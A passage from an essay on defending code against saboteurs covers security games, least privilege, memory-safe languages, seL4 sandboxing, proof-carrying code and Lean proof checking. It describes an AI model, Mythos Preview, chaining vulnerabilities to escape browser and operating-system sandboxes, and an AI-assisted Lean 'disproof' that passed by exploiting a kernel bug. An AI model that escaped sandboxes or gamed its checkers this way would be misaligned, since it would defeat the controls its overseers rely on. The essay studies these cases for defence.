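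In the original two-module example, a defender who trusted this number would audit A about 77% of the time and expect to lose 2.77 instead of 2.86. A perfectly rational attacker would then choose B and raise the loss to 3.08. The expected gain is small because the two sides' interests are exactly opposed. Yang and colleagues tested seven sets of payoffs in which those interests were not exactly opposed. Plans based on quantal response did significantly better than the most cautious plan in all seven, and better than a plan for perfectly rational attackers in six.

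A more cautious method called MATCH later beat plain quantal response without modelling how people choose. It limits how much the defender can lose when an attacker departs from the best option. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, responded with a better model of the attacker. They replaced the expected payoff with

$$w_1x_i+w_2R_i+w_3P_i$$

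where $x_i$ is the chance of meeting a guard, $R_i$ the reward and $P_i$ the penalty. The weights fitted to 33 people's choices imply that a ten-point rise in the chance of meeting a guard put players off about as much as losing 2.7 points of reward. Across 22 sets of payoffs, the new plan did significantly better than MATCH in 13 and worse in one. It also did better than MATCH against Israeli intelligence experts, though by less.

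These models of the attacker consist of one to three numbers, which researchers fit in advance. They seem useful without anything like general cognition. But the players were mostly competing for a few cents, and a spy who has spent two years preparing an attack will probably choose more carefully.

### Checkpoints and dogs at Los Angeles airport

The police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a security game since August 2007. Their program, ARMOR, schedules checkpoints on the roads into the airport and selects which of its eight terminals the dog teams patrol. It gives important targets more protection but keeps the schedule unpredictable. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) reports that the police can override the program.

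ARMOR's designers got the payoffs by interviewing security experts. The program allows for several types of attacker, such as a well-organised group and an amateur, each with its own payoffs and probability. It finds the plan with the best expected result, given how each type would respond.

Before ARMOR, the police kept a checkpoint in one place all day and moved it between days in a fixed sequence, so anyone who recorded the sequence could predict its location. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, calculated that three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule gave better protection than six on a uniformly random one. But this calculation takes ARMOR's own payoffs as correct and assumes that attackers respond to them optimally, so it can't test whether the experts judged the threats correctly.

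Evidence from the airport itself is thin. In January 2009, seven stops turned up firearms, with 22 guns in one of them. Taylor and colleagues, two of whom had helped design ARMOR, call this encouraging but not conclusive. Nobody knows how many weapons got past the checkpoints, or how many the old schedule would have found. The airport had also increased its security budget and could run several checkpoints at once.

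An attack that ARMOR deterred would leave no trace. The cleanest test would be to switch the program off on random days and compare the results, but Taylor and colleagues consider this impractical at best and unethical at worst. They did check how much the schedule depended on the experts' estimates. Quadrupling the defender's loss from every successful attack did not change the schedule with one or three checkpoints, and changed it only a little with two. This is reassuring about one kind of error in the estimates, but they warn that other changes to the payoffs could alter the schedule completely.

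### Patrols against poachers

Poaching is common enough to provide data, which makes predictions easier to test. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) as having three parts: a model that predicts poaching, a game used to decide roughly where to patrol, and a planner that turns those decisions into walkable routes. The model uses features such as rivers, roads, villages and animal density, along with records of earlier patrols. These records are unreliable because rangers often miss well-hidden snares, so finding none doesn't prove that a place was safe.

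In *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019) tested the predictions in parks in Uganda and Cambodia. They chose areas that rangers had rarely visited and did not tell the rangers which ones had a high predicted risk. The table shows the number of one-kilometre squares where the rangers found signs of poaching.

| Predicted risk | Murchison Falls, Uganda | Srepok, Cambodia |
|---|---|---|
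| High | 23 of 54 | 21 of 64 |
| Medium | 12 of 55 | 7 of 65 |
| Low | 3 of 23 | None |

In Uganda, rangers walked about twice as far in each high-risk square as in each low-risk one, which may explain part of the difference. In Cambodia they put similar effort into both, so the result there is more convincing.

In the first month of the experiment in Cambodia, rangers removed over 1,000 snares, compared with 200 or 300 in a usual month. This doesn't show that poaching fell, or that the game worked, because the experiment tested only the predictions. The number of rangers had also more than doubled in two years. An earlier trial in Uganda was inconclusive because it had no control group.

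Snare counts are hard to interpret because finding fewer snares could mean worse predictions or less poaching. *Exploiting Data and Human Knowledge for Predicting Wildlife Poaching* (2018) reports that rangers in China found 22 snares in a two-day test of a similar model, then only seven in 34 later patrols. The rangers thought the decline was mainly due to a government crackdown.

### Audit games

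The closest match to code review comes from hospitals, where employees sometimes look at patients' records without a good reason. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models a hospital that can inspect only one of $n$ record accesses. An employee chooses which one to abuse, knowing the probability that each will be inspected. The hospital finds its best plan by assuming in turn that each access is the employee's preferred target, solving the problem for that case, and keeping the best of the $n$ solutions.

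The hospital also chooses a punishment $x$. If abusing target $i$ is worth $U_i$ when undetected and nothing when detected, the employee's expected payoff is

$$(1-p_i)U_i-p_ix$$

In the two-module example, a punishment of 6.4 would be enough to deter a rational attacker. The defender would audit A 61% of the time and B 39%, and attacking either module would then have a negative expected payoff. Blocki and colleagues represent the choice not to attack by adding a dummy target.

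They also treat severe punishments as a loss to the hospital, because a fearful workplace is less productive. Open-source projects have the same problem. A Linux kernel maintainer who suspected bad faith banned the whole University of Minnesota from contributing, including people who had taken no part in the "hypocrite commits" study. Fining somebody who uses a false name is also hard, though exposure would at least have wasted Jia Tan's two years of work on xz.

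*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several auditors who can each inspect only some of the targets. Code reviewers differ in what they know, so a cryptographer and a graphics programmer might divide a codebase in this way. Reviewers also miss things, which is a harder problem. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) describes extending its guarantees to noisy or partial verification as an open problem.

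### Applications to software and AI

*VCAO* (Mishra, 2026) uses a security game to decide where to look for vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. A language model maps the places where outsiders can supply data and the paths from there to something valuable, such as full control of the machine. The system then solves the game to divide time on fuzzers and other tools among these targets. After each round, it updates its estimates of where flaws are likely to be and solves the game again.

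The main test replayed 847 known flaws on older versions of the kernel. The system scored 1.13 for the severity of the flaws it found per unit of effort, compared with 0.81 for a similar pipeline without the game. The score fell to 0.89 when Mishra replaced the game with a standard rule for dividing effort, and to 0.78 when the system stopped updating its estimates. Learning from the tools therefore helped at least as much as modelling an attacker. The replay had no real attacker who could see the plan and respond, so it tested the search's efficiency more than its robustness.

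In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) suggest using security games during AI development to choose which training data to audit, since the people who label examples could corrupt them on purpose. They would also use the games to divide evaluators between areas such as coding, medicine and law. They present no experiments and say it is unclear how to estimate the payoffs or represent failures that combine several tasks.

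### Targets missing from the list

An inventive attacker may attack a target that the defender never listed. If the original example also had a module C, where an attack causes a loss of 6, and the defender forgot to list it, the attacker would pick C and gain 6 every time, however the defender divided audits between A and B. With C on the list, the defender could hold the expected loss to 120/31, or about 3.9, by auditing A 61% of the time, B 3% and C 35%.

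The objection applies to systems that people use. Milind Tambe, a designer of ARMOR, says in Airport Technology's *Game theory at Los Angeles Airport* that the airport was most worried about a vehicle bomb when it introduced the program. Road checkpoints do little against an attacker on foot. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2020) recounts that PAWS at first planned patrols without accounting for hills and other terrain, and its designers had to add feasible routes later. Mishra's system discards attack paths that score below a threshold, so an attack rated as unlikely may get no attention.

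In code review, the repository provides a complete list of its own files, but attacks can happen outside it. The line that activated the xz backdoor was only in the release package, and the attacker who targeted the Linux kernel in 2003 changed a secondary copy of the source. A defender can add a catch-all target for anything unlisted, but then has to guess how much harm an attack on it would do and find a way to audit it. Removing things that an attacker could reach would also help, by shortening the list.

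A new way of attacking a listed target causes a different problem, because audits might miss it. The defender doesn't need to list every way of hiding a backdoor in module A if the audit would catch them all. But suppose audits catch only a random 80% of attacks. The original plan then allows a loss of 30/7, or about 4.3. The defender can reduce this to about 3.4 by auditing A 82% of the time.

Those figures are too optimistic if the attacker knows which methods the audit misses. An audit that caught 80% of past attacks may catch none of the attacks this attacker would choose, and the expected loss is then 10 whatever the probabilities are. This is the strongest version of the objection, and changing how audits are allocated cannot resolve it. A simple calculation can determine where to send the auditor, but the auditor may need much broader knowledge to recognise an unfamiliar attack.

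## Reducing what an attacker can do

An attack that gets past every reviewer does less harm if the system limits what the malicious code can do. The xz backdoor was dangerous because a compression library ran inside the program that controls logins, with all of that program's powers. Compression only requires reading data and returning a shorter version. If the library had been limited to that, the same malicious code could have damaged compressed data, but it couldn't have let a stranger log in.

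### Least privilege

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) wrote that proving a system prevents all unauthorised use requires showing that "every possible threat has been anticipated". This is close to the second premise of the argument for general cognition. They knew of no way to build a large system without flaws, so they recommended eight design principles that make flaws rarer and less serious.

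Under the principle of least privilege, every program and user has only the powers that the job requires. In an airline's booking system, for example, a reservation agent needs to make and cancel bookings for customers whose names the agent can supply, but only the boarding agent needs to print the passenger list. Someone who bribes the reservation agent can't get the list, and if it leaks, the airline has fewer people to investigate.

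Another principle is to refuse access unless a rule permits it. If the designer forgets to permit a legitimate user, that user will complain and somebody will fix the mistake. Listing everyone to keep out is riskier, because an attacker missing from the list can get in and won't report the mistake.

Following these principles takes a good understanding of what each user and program has to do. That can be hard to work out, but it is much less to understand than everything an attacker might try.

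### Measuring an attack surface

Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, proposed a way to compare how exposed two similar programs are. They identify the points in the code where data enters or leaves, the network connections the program opens, and the files through which an attacker could pass data to it. Each item counts for more if it would give an attacker greater power, and for less if the attacker first needs special access to use it. For the set $M$ of entry and exit points, the total is

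$$\sum_{m\in M}\frac{\text{damage}(m)}{\text{effort}(m)}$$

One of their examples is the mail server Courier. It had 56 points that ran as root and that anyone could reach without logging in. Another 31 ran as root but required a login, and 142 required a login and had only an ordinary user's powers. The researchers set damage at 5 for root and 3 for an ordinary user, and effort at 1 without a login and 3 with one. This gives

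$$56\cdot\tfrac{5}{1}+31\cdot\tfrac{5}{3}+142\cdot\tfrac{3}{3}\approx 474$$

The paper gives 522, which seems to be an arithmetic error. A rival server, Cyrus, scored 384, partly because none of its code ran as root. If Courier's 56 most exposed points had run with an ordinary user's privileges, its total would have fallen to 362.

The calculation requires no assumptions about the attacker's skill or resources, but its result depends on the weights. When Manadhata and colleagues compared two file-transfer servers, one set of weights gave Wu-FTPD a score of 445 and ProFTPD 350, while another set gave ProFTPD the higher score. The score also doesn't measure code quality. A program with a small attack surface may still have many flaws, though they should be harder to reach or less useful to an attacker.

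### Memory-safe languages

The FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview exploited was possible because C lets a program keep writing past the end of a buffer, over whatever is stored there. An attacker can sometimes use this to take control. In ordinary Rust, a memory-safe language, the program would stop with an error. Rust's compiler also rejects code that might use memory after the program has released it. These checks would hinder a saboteur trying to plant such a flaw just as they hinder a programmer about to make one by accident. An attacker may still be able to crash a Rust program, which matters if the program is a server.

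Google has reduced memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android, its phone operating system, mainly by writing new code in Rust, while leaving much of the old C and C++ in place. Android had 223 of these vulnerabilities in 2019 and 85 in 2022, according to the security company ThreatDown, and fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). They made up 76% of all Android vulnerabilities six years before ThreatDown's report. Their share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025).

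Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust by late 2025, and Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in them. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. One flaw is a small sample, but the upper end of a 95% confidence interval would be only about 1.1 per million. The comparison is somewhat biased towards Rust, because people have had many more years to find flaws in the older code.

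The one flaw was in CrabbyAVIF, a program for reading images, and Google caught it before release. Android's memory allocator would have kept attackers from exploiting it anyway, because it surrounds large blocks of memory with areas that no program may touch. A write past the end of such a block crashes the program before it can overwrite anything valuable.

Rust also seems to make reviewing easier. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spend about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes, and that Google's developers undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Many of the developers write both languages, which makes the comparison fairer, although they may choose Rust for different kinds of work.

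### Breaking out of a helicopter's camera

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach. One way to build one is with capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as unforgeable tickets, each giving access to a particular object. On an ordinary desktop computer, a photo viewer can usually open any file its user can open, including the user's tax records. With capabilities, the viewer could receive a ticket for only the photo the user selected. If that photo contained an attack that took over the viewer, the attacker still couldn't use the viewer to open the tax records.

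DARPA tested this approach in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. The main test vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. One computer controls the flying, and a second, the mission computer, communicates with the ground and runs the camera. In the original design, the mission computer ran a single large application on Linux. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that professional attackers compromised it within an hour. The attackers reached the flight computer and could have crashed the helicopter or sent it wherever they liked.

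Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, describe how Boeing's engineers rebuilt the system in stages:

1. They put the whole application inside a virtual machine, which imitates a separate computer. This added no security, but made the next steps possible.
2. They split the application between several virtual machines, with only the necessary connections between them.
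3. They rewrote the most important parts, including communications and encryption, as small separate programs.
4. They assessed the security of the whole system, given what each part could do and which others it could reach.

All of this ran on top of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines that controls access with capabilities. Its designers have proved that it keeps programs apart as specified. The camera software still used ordinary Linux, and the engineers expected it to have vulnerabilities. But an attacker who took it over could do nothing worse to the rest of the system than send false data to the program managing the mission, so that program had to check whatever the camera sent.

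DARPA's *HACMS* says attackers who had the source code and design documents spent six weeks trying to break into the rebuilt helicopter and failed. DARPA then gave them control of the camera's virtual machine, and they couldn't break out of it. They failed again in a test during flight, with people on board.

This is strong evidence that a defence need not be as broad as its attacker. The attackers had general cognition, full information and a foothold inside the system, but the kernel stopped them without any model of what they wanted. People had done the broader thinking beforehand. The designers took their security requirements partly from a public catalogue of known attacks, and between rounds they fixed the weaknesses that the attackers had found.

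One team's failure to break in over six weeks can't show that nobody could, and the trials took place before AI models could write exploits. Ordinary sandboxes have held up less well. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview combined four vulnerabilities in a web browser to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. Klein and colleagues say their method works best when security depends mainly on which parts of a system may communicate, and when those connections don't change while the system runs. This describes a helicopter better than an office computer, where people often install programs and move files between them.

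### Strict parsers

A parser is the part of a program that turns incoming data into a form the rest of the program can use. It is the first part to handle whatever an attacker sends, and DARPA says faulty parsers account for a significant share of successful attacks.

Attacking the FFmpeg flaw that Mythos Preview found required a video frame with more than 65,000 slices. A parser that rejected any frame with more than a thousand slices would have blocked the attack, even if nobody had noticed the flaw. It would also have rejected any unusual but legitimate video that exceeded the limit.

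Strictness is easier with a simple format. A sensor that reports the temperature as exactly two digits can send only 100 different messages, so a tester can try them all. A PDF file can contain fonts, forms, scripts and other files, and no tester could try every combination. Where designers can't simplify a format, they can at least write its parser in a safer language. Google has done this in its Chromium browser for PNG images, web fonts and JSON data.

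The rule on the HACMS aircraft was to execute only well-formed commands from the ground station, but such commands can still do harm. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may order the aircraft to do anything, including crash, because it would be a mistake to limit a legitimate military operator's choices in advance. They acknowledge that there is no straightforward defence against an attacker who steals an authorised user's identity.

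### Rebuilding files

Some security tools treat every email attachment as possibly malicious and make a new file from the parts they classify as safe. Security companies call this content disarm and reconstruction. An ordinary email filter, by contrast, usually has to decide whether an attachment is malicious.

Suppose an accounts department receives an invoice as a Word document with a macro, a small program stored inside the document. The macro downloads malware when someone opens the file. The tool copies the text, tables and pictures into a new document and leaves the macro out. It removes harmless macros too, so it never needs to judge what a macro does or who wrote it, and an attacker gains nothing by disguising one.

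A picture can also carry an attack by exploiting a flaw in the program that displays it. The tool can guard against this by decoding each picture into plain colour values and saving those as a new image. For greater safety, it can turn every page into a picture, but the recipient can then no longer edit or search the text. The tool should run in a sandbox because it has to open the original file, and the file could exploit a flaw in the tool itself.

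Rebuilding a file removes useful things too. It strips out harmless macros, including those a finance team may depend on, which is in effect a false alarm each time. A digital signature will also no longer match the rebuilt file. Rebuilding leaves the text unchanged, so an invoice that asks the victim to pay into a criminal's bank account will arrive intact.

Removing active content usually leaves a document useful, but it is little help with pull requests, because the active content is the code being contributed.

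### Unsafe code and faulty logic

Memory-safe languages let programmers turn off some protections, because code that controls hardware sometimes has to work with raw memory addresses. Rust programmers mark such code `unsafe`. This code makes up about 4% of Android's Rust, or roughly 200,000 lines. At the flaw rate of Android's C and C++, those lines would contain about 200 memory-safety flaws, but Google had found only one. Vander Stoep suggests that this is because `unsafe` leaves most of Rust's checks on and because developers examine the marked code more carefully.

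The exceptions can still be in sensitive places. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw that Mythos Preview found in the unsafe code of a memory-safe virtual machine monitor, the software that isolates cloud customers who share hardware. A malicious customer could write from their virtual machine into the monitor's memory and easily crash the host machine. Mythos Preview could not turn the flaw into a working exploit, but an attacker might be able to use it in combination with other flaws.

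Rust also prevents some errors that have nothing to do with memory. Its compiler rejects `=` where a condition needs `==`, which would have stopped the 2003 attack on the Linux kernel. Rust has no `goto`, and its compiler warns about code that can never run, so Apple's duplicated `goto` line would have been hard to miss. But the compiler will still accept a program that leaves out the check that verifies a server.

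Safer languages therefore protect better against accidental flaws than against a saboteur who can choose what kind of flaw to plant. Nearly all the projects that Wang, Cheng and Xie attacked in *PRWeaver* were written in Python, which is already memory-safe. The edits that let a stolen login survive a password reset did not break any of the language's rules. Android's remaining flaws can also be serious. In December 2026, Google fixed 85, and The Hacker News' *Google Fixes Android Video Decoder and IMS Flaws That Could Allow RCE* (2026) reports that two of them could let an attacker run code on a phone without any action by its owner.

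### Stolen accounts and the PolinRider campaign

Least privilege still leaves people with the permissions they need for their work, and an attacker who takes over an account gets those permissions. The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (2026) describes a campaign that relied on this. Some victims were software developers who applied for fake jobs and received a coding test that contained malware. Running the test infected their computers, and the attackers could then steal the tokens that let these developers change code on GitHub.

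With the tokens, the attackers made forced changes to projects the developers could edit. A forced change can replace a project's existing history instead of adding a new commit to it, so malicious code may appear to belong to an old commit that people have already reviewed. The change doesn't have to go through a pull request, so even an excellent reviewer might never see it. In November 2026, the security company SafeDep reported finding one of the campaign's programs in 375 public repositories belonging to 260 accounts.

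Tighter permissions would have limited the damage. An attacker can't use a token that works for only one project to infect others, and a project can refuse all forced changes. Projects can also require a second person to approve each change, which follows another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles. They compare it to a bank's safe-deposit box that needs two keys, so no single deception or breach of trust is enough to open it.

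A second approver helps only if they can recognise a bad change, though, so the original problem remains. Many projects also have only one maintainer. Collin maintained xz alone until the attacker offered to share the work.

### The cost of rewriting old systems

Most existing software was designed without these protections, and replacing it is expensive. The defenders rewrote about 80,000 of the 100,000 lines of code on the small drone that DARPA used before the helicopter. They were more selective on the helicopter. They left the camera software unchanged, and the flight computer kept a commercial operating system that nobody had proved correct, because the rebuilt mission computer stood between it and the outside world. Google also gets much of the benefit without rewriting everything, by using Rust mainly for new code.

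Language models can translate C into Rust, which probably makes the first draft much less work. A good translation is harder because Rust requires the code to show which part of the program is responsible for a piece of memory, and C code often doesn't specify this. A model can avoid the problem by marking large parts of the new program `unsafe`, but that gives up much of the protection that was the reason for translating it.

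Someone also has to check that the new program does what the old one did. Fuzzing both versions and comparing their behaviour, much as Lily does with updates, can help, but it too misses differences in code that the fuzzer never reaches. Other software may depend on the old program's oddities, including some that its developers would call bugs. AI translation therefore seems likely to save more work in writing the new code than in establishing that it can be trusted.

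Even a perfect translation would not remove the need to review the original. If someone had hidden an extra password in the C version, the Rust version would accept it too.

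## Checking proofs, and the limits of any checker

Code review is hard partly because the reviewer has to work out everything the code might do. A reviewer can pass this work to the author by accepting only code that comes with a proof of its safety. Finding the proof may take great skill, but checking it only requires confirming that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A simple program can do this, however clever or dishonest the author is.

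### Code that carries its own proof

Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes a method in which the recipient of code publishes a safety policy and the code's producer supplies a proof that the code obeys it. The recipient checks the proof once and can then run the code at full speed.

Necula and Lee (1996) give a small example in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*. An operating system keeps a table with one entry for each user's program. Each entry has a tag and a piece of data. A program may always read its own entry, but it may change the data only if the tag isn't zero. Suppose a user wants to install a few instructions that add 1 to the data when the tag isn't zero, and these instructions will run inside the operating system.

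Let $a$ be the address of the tag, with the data 8 bytes later. The operating system guarantees

$$P:\quad \text{read}(a)\ \wedge\ \text{read}(a+8)\ \wedge\ (\text{tag}\neq 0\Rightarrow\text{write}(a+8))$$

where $\text{read}(a)$ means that reading address $a$ is allowed. A fixed procedure then goes through the user's instructions and collects everything that must be allowed for them to run safely. If the code reads both items and writes only after testing the tag, the author has to prove

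$$P\ \Rightarrow\ \text{read}(a+8)\ \wedge\ \text{read}(a)\ \wedge\ (\text{tag}\neq 0\Rightarrow\text{write}(a+8))$$

This is easy to prove, because everything on the right is already in $P$. If a saboteur removes the test, the last part becomes $\text{write}(a+8)$ with no condition. That doesn't follow from $P$ when the tag is zero, so no valid proof exists. Attaching the old proof won't work either, because the operating system derives the formula from the code it received.

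Necula and Lee's own version calculates the addresses in a roundabout way and needs a longer proof. Their checker, about five pages of C, still took only 1.4 milliseconds to approve it on a computer of the time.

This is a clear counterexample to the third premise of the argument for general cognition, that anticipating a strategy takes as much breadth as devising it. The checker has no model of the author and couldn't have written the code or the proof. But it enforces only the published policy, which here covers access to memory, so code that subtracted 1 instead of adding it would pass. The author also has to produce a proof, and Necula and Lee considered the difficulty of automating that step one of the most serious obstacles to wide use of the method.

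### The seL4 kernel

The seL4 kernel, which kept attackers inside the camera software of DARPA's helicopter, has a much more ambitious proof. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe proving that its C code matches an abstract specification of what the kernel should do. Roughly, if $B$ is the set of things a system can do, they proved that

$$B(\text{code})\subseteq B(\text{specification})$$

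According to the seL4 documentation, the proof shows that the kernel implements the specified behaviour "and nothing more". A backdoor is extra behaviour, so the proof would fail for a kernel that had one, unless the specification allowed it.

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written low-level code were correct. For some processors, later proofs cover the executable itself, so a corrupted compiler like Thompson's could no longer add a backdoor unnoticed. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* argues that a clear list of assumptions is an advantage, because people can inspect a few small items instead of thousands of lines of code.

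Extending the proofs has been slow. It was August 2026 before the verification company Proofcraft (2026) announced a proof that seL4 on AArch64, a common processor design, stops programs from learning information without authorisation. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists two further areas of work: versions that run on several processor cores, and protection against timing channels, in which a program leaks a secret through how long an operation takes.

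### Seventeen million lines of Lean

Mathematicians recently used the same approach on a proof too long for anyone to read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Reading one line per second without a break would take more than six months. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct.

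People still had to check that Lean had proved the right theorem. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function $\zeta(s)$ is zero:

$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\neq 1,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\}\ \Rightarrow\ \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

This statement, along with the definition of $\zeta$, was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, where experts had examined it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis 16 months before the proof appeared. Alpöge therefore could not have worded the theorem misleadingly.

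The axioms also needed checking, because Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof and treats each such gap as an additional axiom. A command that lists a theorem's axioms therefore reveals any gaps. In Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the list contains only Lean's three standard axioms.

Finally, people had to trust the program that checked the steps. Lean's official checker, called its kernel, is a small part of the system, and several groups have written independent alternatives. One of these, con-leche, checked the whole proof, a file of about 62 gigabytes, in three and a quarter minutes on a large computer.

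### Guarding against misleading submissions

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to deceive the user or exploit bugs. It puts all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group. This is a sensible precaution, because compiling a Lean file can run other programs. A malicious file could interfere with the checker, or change what the symbols in a theorem mean so that a trivial result looks like a famous one.

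A tool called comparator protects against both tricks. A trusted person writes the theorem's statement in a separate file. Comparator compiles the submission in a sandbox and exports the proof as data that can't run anything. Outside the sandbox, it checks every step of the proof and confirms that the theorem proved matches the one in the trusted file. For the Riemann hypothesis, the community wrote a statement file that relied only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed the match.

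Comparator treats every author as a possible cheat, so it doesn't have to detect whether one is trying to cheat. This adds almost no burden for honest authors.

### When the checker is wrong

A determined author can still attack the checker itself. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, which exploited a missing check (De Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). A week-old copy of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug that its developers had already fixed.

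Lawrence Paulson, who created a rival system called Isabelle, took this as evidence against relying on second checkers. His *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) says he knows of no case where a second checker caught an error that the main one had missed, and compares using one to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. But two days later de Moura reported that OpenAI had used a specialised AI to find several more bugs in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Second checkers do seem to help if people keep them up to date.

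A better remedy is to prove that the checker is correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes how Claude, under close human supervision, wrote the checker con-leche and a proof that it can never accept a contradiction. Lean's official kernel had to check this proof, which assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. A compiler bug could also make con-leche go wrong, so its developers made a second version, con-ron, in a different language with a different compiler, much as Wheeler used a second compiler to expose a corrupted one.

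Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. The risk may grow as people ask AI systems for harder proofs, since exploiting a bug could become easier than finding the proof.

### Proving the wrong thing

A checker can't tell whether a theorem means what its readers think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right:

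$$a^n+b^n\neq c^n\quad\text{for all natural numbers } a,b,c \text{ and all } n\ge 3$$

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$, so the statement is false. This mistake would do little harm, because Lean should never accept a proof of a false statement. A true statement that is weaker than it looks is more dangerous. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of them came with Lean code. According to Xena, in about 38 of those 290 the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume that it did.

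A formal proof can also differ from the written argument it accompanies. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow. The computer-checked theorem stands, but if that is right, the check is no evidence that the written argument is correct.

The Riemann hypothesis takes one line to state once the zeta function is in the library. The correct behavior of software is much harder to state. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input fixes that problem. But a saboteur's program could still sort the list correctly and send a copy to someone else, so the specification has to rule that out too.

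AI has made the proofs themselves much easier to produce. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues' *AlphaProof Code* (2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean to prove security properties of the code behind Signal, the encrypted messaging app. A human guided the agent that wrote the specifications.

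The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which describe the required properties and how the processor works. That is one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof, so people have much less to check, but a mistake could still go unnoticed in 26,000 lines. A saboteur who expected Lean to check the proofs would do better to weaken the specification than to tamper with the proofs. The proofs also don't protect any property outside the specification. For example, a proof about encryption doesn't stop someone from reading messages on an unlocked phone.

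Writing a specification therefore still requires people to think broadly about what could go wrong. As with rules for intrusion detectors, however, they can do this in advance and need to describe only the harm.

### What no program can decide

Some limits apply to every reviewer that is a computer program, including a superintelligent AI. Suppose a program could examine any other program and always say correctly whether it would ever open a shell to the network. Take any program $Q$ and input $w$, and write a new program that does the following:

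1. Simulate $Q$ on $w$, without letting it affect anything outside the simulation.
2. If the simulation finishes, open a shell to the network.

The new program opens a shell if and only if $Q$ finishes on $w$. The perfect reviewer could therefore determine whether any given program finishes on a given input, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Henry Rice extended this in 1953 to every property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or that none have. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a reviewer could try every possible state, but even a small computer has far too many to try.

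Fred Cohen gave a more direct argument about viruses in *Computer Viruses: Theory and Experiments* (1984). Let $D$ be any program that claims to detect all viruses without false alarms. An attacker writes a program $V$ that runs $D$ on $V$ itself and then does the opposite of what $D$ predicts:

| Verdict of $D$ on $V$ | What $V$ does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Virus | Nothing | False alarm |
| Harmless | Spreads | Missed virus |

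$D$ is wrong either way. A more intelligent detector doesn't help, because $V$ contains a copy of whatever detector the defender uses.

A reviewer can avoid this problem if it is allowed to reject some harmless programs. A proof-carrying code system, for example, rejects any program that comes without a valid proof of safety. Suppose $V$ runs such a checker on itself and spreads only if the checker accepts it. If the checker's rules are sound, no valid proof that $V$ is safe can exist, since acceptance would make $V$ spread. The checker therefore rejects $V$, and because $V$ then does nothing, the rejection is a false alarm, though only about a very unusual program.

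Any checker that never accepts a harmful program must reject some harmless ones. This is usually tolerable, because an honest author can rewrite the program so that it is easier to prove safe. Necula and Lee suggest adding a run-time test, such as a check that an address is within the permitted range. This simplifies the proof but slows the program.

### Backdoors that no inspection can find

Proof checking requires a specification, and a learned spam filter doesn't have one. Nobody can define exactly which messages are spam, which is why the filter had to learn from examples. A buyer can only test the filter and inspect its parameters.

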